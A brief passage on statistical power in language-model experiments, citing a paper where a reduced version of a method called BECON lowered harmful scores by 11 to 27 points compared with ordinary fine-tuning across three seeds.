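Three seeds can still be enough to detect a large effect. In the same paper, a reduced version of BECON, tested on another language model with three seeds, had a harmful score 11 to 27 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the task. The standard deviation between seeds was never more than 1.5.
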